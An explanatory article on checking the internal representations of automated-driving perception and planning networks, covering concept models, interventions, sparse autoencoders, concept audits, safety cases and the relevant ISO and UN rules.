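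Random labels show how high a score can get without any real link to the concept. Kim and colleagues compared TCAV scores with those from random sets of images. When the concept is labeled with masks, the engineer can swap the masks between photographs, so that each "leg" mask belongs to the wrong picture, and retrain the concept model. The masks keep their usual size and place in the image, so this control also shows how much a model gains from the usual position of legs.

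A random network has the same layers as the detector but untrained weights. It still passes on some colours and edges, which may be enough for a concept like "red". Suppose a "leg" model has a set IoU of 0.30 on the trained detector, 0.12 on the random network and 0.04 with exchanged outlines. The difference between the first two scores suggests that training the detector accounts for 0.18 of the 0.30. If the random network also gave 0.30, the "leg" model would be no evidence that the detector had learned anything about legs. Neither the stability study nor the background study includes these two baselines.

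A concept model should be tested on types of background that were absent from its training data. For example, an engineer might train on all scenes except roads, then test on roads. In the background study, two of the three kinds of random training background came from the same collection as the test scenes. The third, scenes from an image generator, came from a separate source.

A report on a check should give the concept model's score for each object size and background, and separately for the objects the detector missed. Suppose a "leg" model finds the legs of 760 of the 950 pedestrians the detector recognises, but of only 10 of the 50 it misses. The model's overall rate is 77 per cent, but the limb rule can reveal at most 10 of the misses.

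## Concepts found without labels and tested by changing them

A concept model that passes all these controls shows that a layer contains information about legs, but the detector's later layers may not use it. The limb rule would then compare the person boxes with information the detector didn't use to produce them. An engineer can test whether the output depends on a concept by changing the concept in the layer and measuring how the output changes. This intervention makes an actual change, which can be large, whereas TCAV's sensitivity score predicts the effect of a very small one.

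### Removing a concept from a layer

In the earlier example, three filters gave the values (2, 0, 1) at one position, and the "leg" vector, scaled to length 1, was about (0.67, −0.67, 0.33). Their dot product, 1.67, tells how far the activation extends in the direction of "leg". To remove the concept, the engineer subtracts 1.67 times the vector:

(2, 0, 1) − 1.67 × (0.67, −0.67, 0.33) ≈ (0.89, 1.11, 0.44).

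The result has a dot product of 0 with the "leg" vector. Suppose the rest of the network computes its "person" score as 0.6 times the first value plus 0.3 times the third. Removing "leg" lowers the score from 1.5 to about 0.67, so this network uses the concept. Another network might compute the score as 0.5 times the first value plus 0.5 times the second. Its score stays at 1.0 after the removal, although a concept model would find "leg" equally well in both networks. To strengthen a concept, the engineer adds a multiple of its vector.

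The example also shows how an intervention can mislead. The second filter was inactive, and removing "leg" raised its value to 1.11. If that filter responds to tree trunks, the later layers now receive evidence of a tree that is not in the image. More generally, the changed values may form a combination that no image produces and that the later layers were never trained on. The score could then drop because the input is unusual.

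Setting a value to its average over many images, instead of to 0, reduces this risk. An engineer can also leave the layer alone and edit the image, for example by painting over a pedestrian's legs. The layer's values then still come from an image, but the edit may also change other things, such as the shadow on the road.

### Which filters a detector uses

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, trace a single detection back through the network to the filters that contributed to it. They treat each filter as one concept, so they need no labels. Their method, L-CRP, starts with the score of one box and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, in proportion to what each contributed:

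R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, and z_j is the sum of all contributions to neuron j. If the network's score for "frisbee" is 4, and a filter for round edges contributed 3 and a filter for dog fur contributed 1, then the filters' relevances are 3 and 1. The program repeats this division layer by layer down to the pixels. If it passes back only one filter's share, the result is a map of where in the image that filter's evidence lies.

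The researchers applied L-CRP to four networks, including the object detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 and a UNet that labels every pixel of street scenes. To check the relevance scores, they set filters to 0 one after another and measured how much the output fell. In all four networks, the output fell faster when they started with the most relevant filters than when they started with the most active ones. A filter can be very active because of another object in the picture, such as the rider when the network is detecting the horse.

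Each filter also receives a context score, the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object's box. The researchers compared these scores with how much each filter's relevance changed when they replaced the background with noise or plain colour. The correlation was between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on the network.

With these scores, Dreyer and colleagues found that YOLOv6 used filters for dogs to detect frisbees. When they painted over the dog in one photograph, the network missed the frisbee. Setting the dog filters to 0 lowered the frisbee's raw score by about 6 per cent in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. This dependence is small, lowering the confidence from 0.88 to 0.87 for a raw score of 2.0. Painting over the dog removes all the information the network might use from it and may also alter the pixels around the frisbee.

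Dreyer and colleagues found that a network relied more on people when recognising surfboards than the reverse. In the training data, 97 per cent of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appear with a surfboard. In some pictures, setting three background filters to 0 was enough to make the network miss the surfboard. A bicycle detector that relied on riders in the same way could miss a bicycle lying in the road, but the biases demonstrated in the study do not come from traffic scenes.

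### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A single filter often has several uses. For example, one filter in YOLOv6 responds to a wavy texture found in blankets, feathers and the water around boats. A sparse autoencoder is used to find directions in the layer's output rather than single filters, also without labels. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct that output as a combination of a few features, each represented by a direction, while the network under test stays unchanged.

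Suppose a layer has two neurons, which output x = (1.3, 1.5) for one image, and the autoencoder has three features. The encoder computes a value for each feature, which in this simplified example is the dot product of x with the feature's direction.

| Feature | Direction | Encoded value | Value after keeping the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.50 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.98 | 1.98 |

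The autoencoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to 0. In this example k is 1, so only C remains. The decoder multiplies each remaining value by the feature's direction and adds the results, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58). The loss is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

‖x − x̂‖² = (1.3 − 1.19)² + (1.5 − 1.58)² ≈ 0.02.

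It would be 2.25 with A alone and 1.69 with B alone. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder over many images, so recurring directions tend to get their own features.

Some autoencoders have no fixed k and add a penalty for active features to the loss. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used

L = mean squared error + 0.01 · mean |z|,

where z stands for the feature values. This autoencoder rewrites the 768 values that an aircraft classifier computes at each grid position as a combination of features from a set of 8,192.

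To name feature C, an engineer looks at the images in which its value is highest. If they all show cars waiting at a red light, the engineer names it after that. The name may leave something out. One of Sharma's features responds mainly to the rear landing gear, but also to the area around the engines, and only on the Boeing 737. An engineer who called it "landing gear" would wrongly expect it to respond to other aircraft.

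The best examples also don't show the images on which a feature should respond but doesn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested this on a language model by generating new texts similar to those that activated each feature most. Of 1,347 features with a clear meaning, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts. If the same happens in a driving network, a feature that looks like "pedestrian" in the ten images that activate it most may fail to respond to many other pedestrians.

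Sharma also describes two controls for interventions on features. One switches off a random feature instead of the chosen one. The other passes the layer's output through the autoencoder without switching off any features, because an imperfect reconstruction can itself change the network's output.

### Features in front of a trajectory scorer

End-to-end driving networks plan a path from camera images and the vehicle's own motion, without a separate detector whose boxes an engineer could check. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) attached sparse autoencoders to two of these networks, GTRS and iPad, and used recorded drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. Both networks score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has separate outputs for progress, collisions, traffic lights and other criteria, whereas iPad predicts the overall score.

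The layer directly before the scoring module outputs one vector for each candidate path, and the autoencoder processes these vectors. Motzkus and Bernhard tried several autoencoder settings on GTRS and measured how much of the variation in the layer's output each autoencoder reproduced, and how closely its best-matching features followed the vehicle's speed, acceleration and driving command. They also ran GTRS with each autoencoder inserted and calculated the driving score, which combines all the criteria. Without an autoencoder, this score was 0.524.

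| Features | Active at once | Variation reproduced | Match with the vehicle's own state | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.552 |

They chose the version with 256 features, which had the best match. The last column shows how sensitive the network is to small changes in this layer. With no features switched off, an autoencoder that reproduced 98 per cent of the variation lowered the driving score by 0.106, and another raised it by 0.028.

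Several of the discovered features concern perception. Some respond to a car ahead, with different features for different distances, types and colours, and feature 162 responds to yellow road markings at left turns. In iPad, removing the rear camera image changed no feature, and Motzkus and Bernhard found that the camera had no measurable influence on the output. This is useful to engineers, who would otherwise assume that the network takes account of traffic behind the vehicle.

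Other results show how the network uses what it has recognised. In one scene, feature 162 was highly active because a left turn was possible, but it counted against the path that GTRS chose, which went straight on. To measure how much each feature affected each score, the researchers replaced the feature's value with its average and recorded the change. The "car ahead" features affected every score, and they affected the collision scores much more for paths that would hit the car, as one would hope. One of them, feature 58, also affected the traffic-light score. A car close ahead often means the vehicle is approaching a junction, so the network seems to have learned to treat the car as a sign of a traffic light.

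Finally, the researchers set three features to 0 throughout the evaluation data.

| Measure | Autoencoder inserted | Three features set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Stays on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| No collision at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeps enough time to a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Obeys traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

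The driving score rose by 0.097, or by 0.069 compared with the original network. The vehicle would have made less progress, because the changed network tended to select slower, more cautious paths. Motzkus and Bernhard chose feature 177 because it negatively influenced several scores, and features 59 and 71 because they were also influential and closely correlated with it.

The paper never names these three features, so the improvement does not show that understanding a concept helped to correct the network. It also doesn't report the effect of switching off three random features. That control matters because changing the autoencoder's settings alone moved the driving score by similar amounts. Perhaps any disturbance that favours slow paths would have raised the score.

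### Features inside a single-camera planner

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a smaller network, SMTS, which uses one front camera, four seconds of past motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). The past motion and the instruction set the starting values of a single vector, the query. Four transformer blocks then add information from the image to the query. The network derives 50 candidate five-second paths from the query, which also helps to score them.

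The data came from a Waymo collection of rare situations, such as roadworks and complicated junctions. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder on the query after each block, using 415,663 examples. Each autoencoder has 384 features, as many as the query has values, and keeps 24 of them active. The researchers analysed the features of the last block's autoencoder on 106,360 further scenes.

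Many of these features were active in the same scenes and formed four groups. Two groups were most active when the vehicle drove straight on, one at low speed and one at high speed, and the other two corresponded to left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route instruction in 98.3 per cent of cases. The query contains the instruction and the past motion as inputs from the start, so this result shows only that four blocks of processing did not erase them, not how the network understands roads.

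The researchers measured how much the features depend on the image by running 9,000 images with every combination of three instructions and two vehicle histories, stopped and moving steadily. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5 per cent. The instruction and the history accounted for the remaining two thirds. These shares depend on the combinations chosen, some of which would be odd in practice, such as a stopped vehicle in the middle of a fast road.

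Edited images give more direct evidence about perception. An image generator turned 193 green lights red and added 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs, while the other inputs stayed the same. In one published example, the red light strongly shifted a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. Some edits were flawed, including one in which the generator placed a stop sign in an odd position and deleted parked cars.

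The researchers then raised single features directly. Raising feature 137 had the clearest effect on braking, which increased in all 64 tested scenes, by 0.7 standard deviations on average. This shows that the output depends on the feature, but not that the feature represents anything visible. To test that, they compared each feature's response to the edits with its effect on braking when raised. If a feature rises when a light turns red, raising it directly should make the vehicle brake.

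The two effects had the expected signs in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between the effects was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edits explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking. Gagvani and colleagues describe the agreement as consistently positive, but acknowledge that some features that respond to the edits do not have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

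They made a similar comparison with ordinary scenes, checking whether raising a feature that tends to be active when the planned path moves sideways also moves the path sideways. The association predicted the effect fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 across features. The correlation was 0.43 for braking and −0.29 for the curvature of the path. An engineer who named a feature "sharp bend" from the scenes in which it was active could therefore be wrong about what it does. The researchers suggest that the curvature result reflects how sensitive that measure is to small changes.

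The features also helped a small additional network choose better among the 50 paths, reducing the average distance from the path actually driven by 3.44 per cent, or about 5 centimetres. Using the query's ordinary values instead of the features reduced it by 2.74 per cent, so most of the benefit did not require an autoencoder. All of these results compare planned paths with recordings. The altered planner never drove, even in a simulator, so the effect of an intervention on the next few seconds of traffic is unknown.

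### A red light or a decision to stop

Both studies examined layers close to the output, which have already combined what the camera shows with what the vehicle might do. A feature that increases braking and rises when a light turns red might represent either the light or the decision to stop. Adding a pedestrian to the scene could distinguish the two, because a feature for stopping should respond to the pedestrian and a feature for red lights should not. Gagvani and colleagues do not report how many of their features pass such a test.

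A layer near the output may also have lost information that an earlier layer contains, as may have happened with vehicles in adjacent lanes in the Audi network. If an autoencoder at the end of a planner finds no feature for cyclists, an earlier layer may still have represented them, and later layers may have dropped the information because it did not affect the path. An engineer studying perception would need to attach autoencoders to the layers that process the image, which neither study did.

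### Judging a feature after finding it

Someone wrote down the limb rule before the check, but when a program discovers the features, a person judges afterwards whether each one should matter for the output. The "car ahead" feature should affect the collision scores but not the traffic-light score, because a car can stop for many reasons and a red light also applies on an empty road. The engineer can test this judgement by changing the feature in scenes without a traffic light and checking that the traffic-light score stays the same.

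A judgement made after the fact can be too generous. Motzkus and Bernhard offer a reason why the "car ahead" features influence each score they discuss. For example, they suggest that the car affects the drivable-area score because it shows a safe path. This may be true, but people can find a plausible reason for almost any connection. If an engineer lists the expected connections before seeing the results, the list becomes a test that the network can fail.

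*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the same institute as L-CRP that works with such a list. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the 30 or so image patches that activate it most, turns them into vectors with a model related to CLIP, and averages the vectors. The average represents the neuron in the same vector space as written captions, so an engineer can type "watermark" and find the neurons closest to it.

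For an audit, a person lists the valid and spurious concepts for a class. SemanticLens then scores a neuron on each concept by subtracting the neuron's similarity to an empty caption from its similarity to the concept. Suppose a neuron's similarity is 0.24 to "curved horns", 0.18 to "palm tree" and 0.20 to the empty caption. Its score is then 0.04 for the valid concept and −0.02 for the spurious one, so it counts as valid. If no concept on either list has a positive score, the neuron is "unexpected" and a person has to inspect it.

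In an audit of an image classifier's neurons for the class "ox", horns and short fur were on the list of valid concepts, but the classifier also used neurons for carts and palm trees, which often appear in photographs of oxen. The classifier did not rely on valid concepts alone for any of 26 further classes. For example, snow contributed to the class "shovel".

To see how much this matters, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures that contained the spurious objects but no ox. Pictures with only one of these objects nearly always got a lower "ox" score than pictures of real oxen. When a picture combined a cart, palm trees and an Indian person, the classifier ranked "ox" among its top five classes more than half the time. It still scored real oxen higher most of the time, with an AUC of 0.91.

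An audit of a driving network would need similar lists, and the entries would be debatable. For example, a cycle lane makes a cyclist more likely, so the network can reasonably use the lane as a cue, but it must also find cyclists where there is no lane. The experiments with SemanticLens used general photographs and images of skin. The tool also depends on a CLIP-like model, whose errors could put a neuron on the wrong list.

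### Unnamed features and missing concepts

Many discovered features are never named. Motzkus and Bernhard think it is generally infeasible to name every feature. Some features may represent lighting or weather, which a heatmap cannot show well, and others may represent the composition of a whole scene. The four groups found by Gagvani and colleagues contain 161 of the 384 features, and the names apply to the groups rather than to individual features. An unnamed feature can still have a large effect on driving, as the three that GTRS lost did, but nobody can say whether that effect agrees with domain knowledge.

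The set of features also depends on the autoencoder. In GTRS, larger autoencoders spread the vehicle's speed and acceleration over several features. Tian and colleagues describe a related problem in language models, in which a general feature does not activate when a more specific one does. A "vehicle" feature might not activate for lorries once the autoencoder has a lorry feature, and an engineer could mistake this for a weakness of the driving network. In their tests, the features of wider autoencoders responded less reliably on average.

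Concept vectors trained from labels vary between runs, and autoencoder features may too, but neither driving study reports retraining the same autoencoder from different starting values. The groups in SMTS also depend on the correlation above which two features count as connected. A threshold of 0.20 gave one large group, 0.35 gave four, and 0.40 gave six. The four main groups remained at 0.40, and a second grouping method gave 94 per cent of the features the same label as the first.

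A missing concept is harder to notice than an odd one because, as in concept mining, nothing appears for a concept the network does not represent. Finding the gap requires a list of concepts that should be present. With such a list, SemanticLens found no neuron for two breeds of cattle, Angus and Hereford, and its developers suggest adding training data for them. But a combination of neurons may still represent either breed, so an engineer could check by fitting a labelled concept model to the same layer before collecting more data.

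## What these checks contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It begins with a claim about the whole system, such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on motorways in daylight". Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result or a proof. Every division rests on assumptions, and writing them down lets a reviewer dispute one without disputing the whole case.

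### Where evidence about layers enters

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020) gives a template for the part of a safety case that concerns a neural network. Its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. The argument covers every hazard and every fault in the network that could lead to one. Engineers have to show that such faults are unlikely, and that the system prevents, detects or mitigates those that remain.

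To show that faults are unlikely, the engineers argue that the network performs safely on a representative test set, that it is robust to relevant changes in its input, and that it uses correct concepts and relations. Checks on internal representations mainly support the last claim. Schwalbe and Schels divide it into two parts, that the network represents the concepts its task needs and that it reasons sensibly with them. A classifier for speed limit signs, for example, has to distinguish digits. The set IoU of a concept model is evidence about representation, while an extracted rule, a proof or a score for the limb rule is evidence about reasoning.

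If the limb rule runs in the vehicle as a monitor, it can also support another claim in the template, that the system detects remaining faults. However, the published version missed most faulty images whenever its alarms were reliable.

The template gives no way to calculate how much a piece of evidence lowers the probability of a fault. No formula converts a set IoU of 0.33 for legs into a number of missed pedestrians, so engineers have to use their judgement to argue that the value is good enough.

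### Enforcing concepts and splitting the network

Schwalbe and Schels propose training a network further to add any concept it lacks, which they call concept enforcement. Engineers first choose the concepts, either from the vocabulary behind a synthetic image generator or from concepts that similar networks use. They then write rules with these concepts and check the rules with a solver. If the network breaks a rule, they retrain it with the counterexamples and a loss that penalises violations. One proposed rule is that pedestrian detection should not depend on the colour of people's clothing.

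Schwalbe and Schels expect that enforcing concepts will not reduce accuracy, because earlier networks improved when researchers trained them on related concepts. However, the network can still place its bounding boxes without using an enforced concept, so engineers would also have to test whether removing the concept changes the boxes.

The other proposal, modularisation, splits a trained network at a layer whose outputs people can interpret. Engineers identify the learned concepts, delete weak connections, cut the network into smaller ones, retrain these if necessary and assess each separately. In a pedestrian detector, one part might turn the image into masks for heads and limbs, and the other might use the masks to draw bounding boxes. The split simplifies the safety case only if little besides the interpretable outputs passes between the parts. If the layer has 256 filters and the identified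 concepts account for 20 of them, the part that draws the boxes still receives the outputs of 236 unexplained filters.

Schwalbe and Schels tried neither workflow. Their experiment tested whether concept models could find digits using the internal representations of a traffic sign classifier, which distinguished 15 kinds of German sign with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Each concept model used a window of 3 by 4 grid positions, large enough to cover a whole digit, because a 3 and a 5 have the same lower half. For the digit 3, concept models trained with binary cross-entropy had a mean set IoU of 0.09, which rose to 0.47 when they first learned to classify single windows as containing the digit or not. The same classifier therefore seemed to represent the digit badly or fairly well depending on how the researchers fitted the concept model, and a safety case would have to justify the fitting method.

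### Tracing one claim to a test result

The template has no branch for partly hidden pedestrians, but an engineer could build one from the template's parts. Each row in this illustration supports the one above it.

| Claim or evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The detector finds pedestrians who are partly hidden | "Partly hidden" has a definition that fits real traffic, such as 20 to 80 per cent of the body covered |
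| The network can recognise a person from visible limbs | Limbs are what usually remains in view, rather than a head above a parked car |
| A layer represents the visible limbs | The concept models respond to limbs and not to the pavement |
| Where the layer represents a limb, the detector reports a person | The reported person is the one the limb belongs to, not an adult standing behind a child |
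| Test result: the detector reports 665 of 700 people whose limbs the concept models find | The test images resemble what the vehicle's camera will record |

The test result of 95 per cent covers only people whose limbs the concept models find. Suppose the test set contains another 300 pedestrians who are partly hidden, and the detector detects 240 of them. It then detects 905 out of 1,000 overall, or 90.5 per cent. This direct measurement is better evidence than the rule for the claim at the top of the table.

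The rule adds information about the 95 misses. In 35 of them, a layer represented a limb but the detector reported no person, so the later layers are a good place to look for the cause. In the other 60, the concept models found no limbs, so the information may have been lost earlier or the concept models may have failed. The rule can also run on recordings without pedestrian labels, whereas the direct measurement needs them.

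### What the standards and UN rules require

ISO 26262 covers the functional safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could still prevent it. The rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian even though all its hardware and software work as designed.

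According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026), neither the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 nor the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), describes properties of AI systems that engineers can use to build a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. Pavlitska and colleagues list redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation among its recommended measures. ISO moved the document to the "to be revised" stage on 10 February 2026.

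ISO documents are not laws, although a contract or a regulation can make them binding. The United Nations has prepared two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems that can have legal force:

| Rules | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established on 24 June 2026; countries apply it through their own law |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force; the period for objections runs until the end of January 2027 |

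Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, voted for the global regulation, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026). Under the United Nations treaty notice (2026), the draft UN Regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object within six months of 30 July 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force in about a month, which conflicts with this notice.

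Under the new rules, a manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, show that its test environments are credible, and monitor and report how its vehicles perform on the road. It must also present a safety case and combine virtual, track and road tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks.

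None of the public summaries of these standards and rules mentions a duty to inspect a network's internal representations, though the full texts may. Based on the summaries, a manufacturer can include a concept check in its safety case but is not required to.

Approval authorities may also have difficulty judging such a check. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group*, which concerns a UN group on AI in vehicles, says these authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing development with AI. UN experts are preparing guidance on the new rules, but the draft explains existing requirements "without introducing new obligations", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

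### What KI Absicherung and KI Wissen reported

Two German research projects worked on these questions with carmakers and suppliers. KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with 24 partners and a budget of 41 million euros. It aimed to develop a method for finding, measuring and reducing the weaknesses of AI functions and for turning the results into a safety argument. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* (2022) announced that the project had created "an industry consensus" on such a method and would take its results to the ISO/PAS 8800 committee.

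The announcement contains no measurements. Schwalbe published concept scores for the detector trained on the project's rendered images, but they describe one detector's layers and do not test the project's safety argument.

KI Wissen ("AI knowledge"), a project with 15 partners and a budget of more than 25 million euros, began in January 2021 and presented its results in March 2024. According to Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024), one of its four sub-projects was meant to develop a plausibility check for decisions that do not conform to formalised knowledge. Continental reports 17 patent applications but no error rates for the check.

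Other partners' public accounts are similar. In *Safe, data-efficient autonomous driving with knowledge-augmented AI*, the research institute fortiss claims that knowledge "significantly improves" safety and data efficiency, but again gives no figures. The engineering company e:fs TechHub built a causal model of physical relationships and used it to trace the causes of wrong decisions. According to the abstract of its final report, *KI Wissen*, it evaluated the method on lane changes. That work concerns driving decisions, not the layers of a perception network.

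Neither these accounts nor the studies of individual networks identify a vehicle on sale that checks its perception network's layers against domain knowledge. One of the networks studied came from Audi, but the proofs about it are research results and do not show that Audi uses the method in its products. Manufacturers may run such checks without publishing them.

### Who chooses the rules

One of KI Wissen's three use cases was detecting occluded pedestrians, so its participants had to decide which knowledge might help. *What does AI need to know to drive* (Grundt, Rakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project lacked guidance on how to identify relevant knowledge and how to choose a way of training it into a network. The paper also cites interviews in which ten developers of safety-critical machine learning said that safety standards gave little help with selecting data or specifying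 monitors.

Grundt and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a test of whether knowledge is relevant to a network. It is relevant if the network fails a requirement, engineers train the knowledge into it, and the resulting network meets the requirement in all the conditions it was designed for. Since nobody can test all those conditions, the procedure uses simulated scenarios and gives only an indication of relevance.

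Suppose a detector misses 12 per cent of partly hidden pedestrians and the requirement allows 5 per cent. If engineers retrain it with the limb rule and the miss rate drops to 4 per cent, the rule is relevant by this definition. If the detector obeys the rule more often but still misses 12 per cent, the retraining has not produced the benefit the engineers wanted, even though a concept check alone would show an improvement.

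The definition does not require the added knowledge to be the smallest addition that works. Retraining on the same images without the limb rule might also have reduced the misses to 4 per cent, so the engineers would need that comparison before crediting the rule. The result applies only to this network and training method. Grundt and colleagues test driving behaviour rather than network layers, and describe the expected benefits for AI development as theoretical.

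Legal experts can help turn vague wording in traffic law into numbers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes researchers who used court decisions to define the "sufficient distance" that German law requires between vehicles. No court has defined how much of a leg must be visible before a detector should report a person, so engineers have to decide this themselves.

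### Exceptions can hide errors

A person in a wheelchair satisfies the rule that limbs belong to people but may break other rules. A check that applies the rule "a person above a wheel is a cyclist" would reject the correct label "pedestrian". If the system then changed the label to "cyclist", the planner might predict that the person will move much faster. A pedestrian carrying a mattress may have every body part hidden behind it. The reversed limb rule, which requires a body part in every person box, would then flag a correct detection.

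One remedy is to write exceptions into the rules. Manas and colleagues describe a system for traffic law in which a basic rule forbids crossing a solid line and an exception allows it for passing a stalled vehicle with caution. For the mattress, the rule could become "every person box contains a body part or a carried object".

Suppose the person box has a truth value of 0.9, the best body-part value inside it is 0.2, and a new concept model gives "carried object" a value of 0.7. In Gödel logic, the original rule has the value max(1 − 0.9, 0.2) = 0.2 and raises an alarm of 0.8. Adding an exception for carried objects raises the rule's value to 0.7 and lowers the alarm to 0.3.

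The exception also weakens the check. If the detector mistakes a mattress leaning against a wall for a person, the "carried object" model may again output 0.7, and the alarm is again 0.3. To tell the two cases apart, the check needs a concept such as "carried by someone", which is harder to label and to find in a layer. Each exception therefore adds another concept model with its own errors.

Engineers can also limit the harm by ranking rules. Manas and colleagues describe "rulebooks", in which avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the centre of the lane. A similar ranking in perception could stop an alarm from deleting a detected person unless another sensor confirms that the space is empty. The pedestrian with the mattress would still cause an unnecessary alarm, but the planner would continue to receive the detection.

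### When the rule set is complete

Most research on traffic law covers only part of the law, such as motorway driving, and Manas and colleagues call encoding a full traffic code daunting. A traffic code at least has a fixed text that engineers can work through. No one has a list of everything people know about how pedestrians look, so nobody can check whether a set of anatomical rules is complete.

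Engineers can measure how many known errors the rules flag. Suppose a detector misses 200 pedestrians in a test, and the limb rule flags 60 of them. A rule about heads flags 50, of which 35 are new, and a rule about bicycles flags 20, of which 5 are new. Together the rules flag 100 misses. The small gain from the last rule suggests that more rules of the same kind will add little, though half the misses remain unflagged. If the test set contains no wheelchair users, engineers also cannot use it to find out whether the rules fail for them.

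More rules may not help catch the remaining missed pedestrians if the network's layers retain no information about them. Schwalbe divides the errors of vision networks into poor generalisation, poor robustness, and faults in internal representation or logic. Concept rules mainly address representation and logic, so even a very good set would not replace tests on new and distorted images.

### Setting the alarm and responding to it

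For some traffic rules, engineers can base the threshold on human behaviour. Manas and colleagues report that researchers have used hundreds of recorded lane changes to determine how far a car can drift sideways before it interferes with others. Human driving offers no similar norm for the output of a "leg" model, so engineers have to choose its threshold by weighing missed errors against false alarms.

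Even a low false alarm rate may be too high on the road. A camera that takes 10 images per second produces 36,000 in an hour. If the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, it raises 36 false alarms per hour. Requiring an alarm in three successive images would reduce this number, but successive images are similar, so a lamp post that looks like a leg in one may look like a leg in the next two. This requirement would also delay the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

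The acceptable alarm threshold depends on the response to an alarm. In development, an engineer can look at the image and decide whether the concept model, the rule or the detector is wrong, so many false alarms are tolerable. In traffic, the system has to react without this diagnosis. Monitors for planning can reject a planned path or trigger emergency braking, but braking hard for every suspected leg would endanger the traffic behind. A milder response is to slow down and treat the flagged area as possibly occupied until another sensor or a later image shows whether it is.

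Pavlitska and colleagues rate the safety impact of implausible outputs as relatively low. In their example, a false obstacle causes a wrong manoeuvre, and they assume that a driver could possibly regain control, which is impossible in a driverless vehicle. A breach of the limb rule may also mean that the network missed a pedestrian. That belongs under the more serious hazard they describe for poor generalisation, a collision with fatal injuries. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and are not based on accident data.

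Their safety goal for plausibility is to check the perception system's outputs, which does not require access to its layers. Their goal for explainability is to let engineers monitor and trace perception failures. A stored record of rule breaches, with the concept masks and boxes for each, would contribute more to the explainability goal.

### What to repeat after retraining

According to a document on AI in vehicle safety systems that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, retraining creates a new version of the system, which needs new validation, verification and assessment, as well as a controlled software update under UN Regulation No. 156. Retraining also complicates concept checks because the filters may change their roles.

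In the earlier example, a "leg" model with the weights (1, −1, 0.5) and the bias −1.5 turned the activations (2, 0, 1) into a confidence of 0.73. If retraining swaps the roles of the first two filters, the same leg produces (0, 2, 1), and the old model computes a sum of −3 and a confidence of 0.05. The old model no longer detects the leg, although the network represents it as clearly as before.

How much work engineers have to repeat depends on whether the retraining changed the layer that the concept models use or an earlier one.

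| Part of the check | If that layer or an earlier one changed | If only later layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules and labelled images | Keep | Keep |
| Concept models and their controls | Fit and test again | Keep |
| Recorded ranges of neuron values | Record again | Keep |
| Proofs about the output | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rule scores and alarm thresholds | Measure again | Measure again |
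| Ordinary detection tests | Repeat | Repeat |

Keeping the labels saves most of the manual work if the camera and intended conditions stay the same. Engineers could save more by splitting the network at a concept layer, because they could then retrain the part that draws the boxes and keep the concept models for the part before it.

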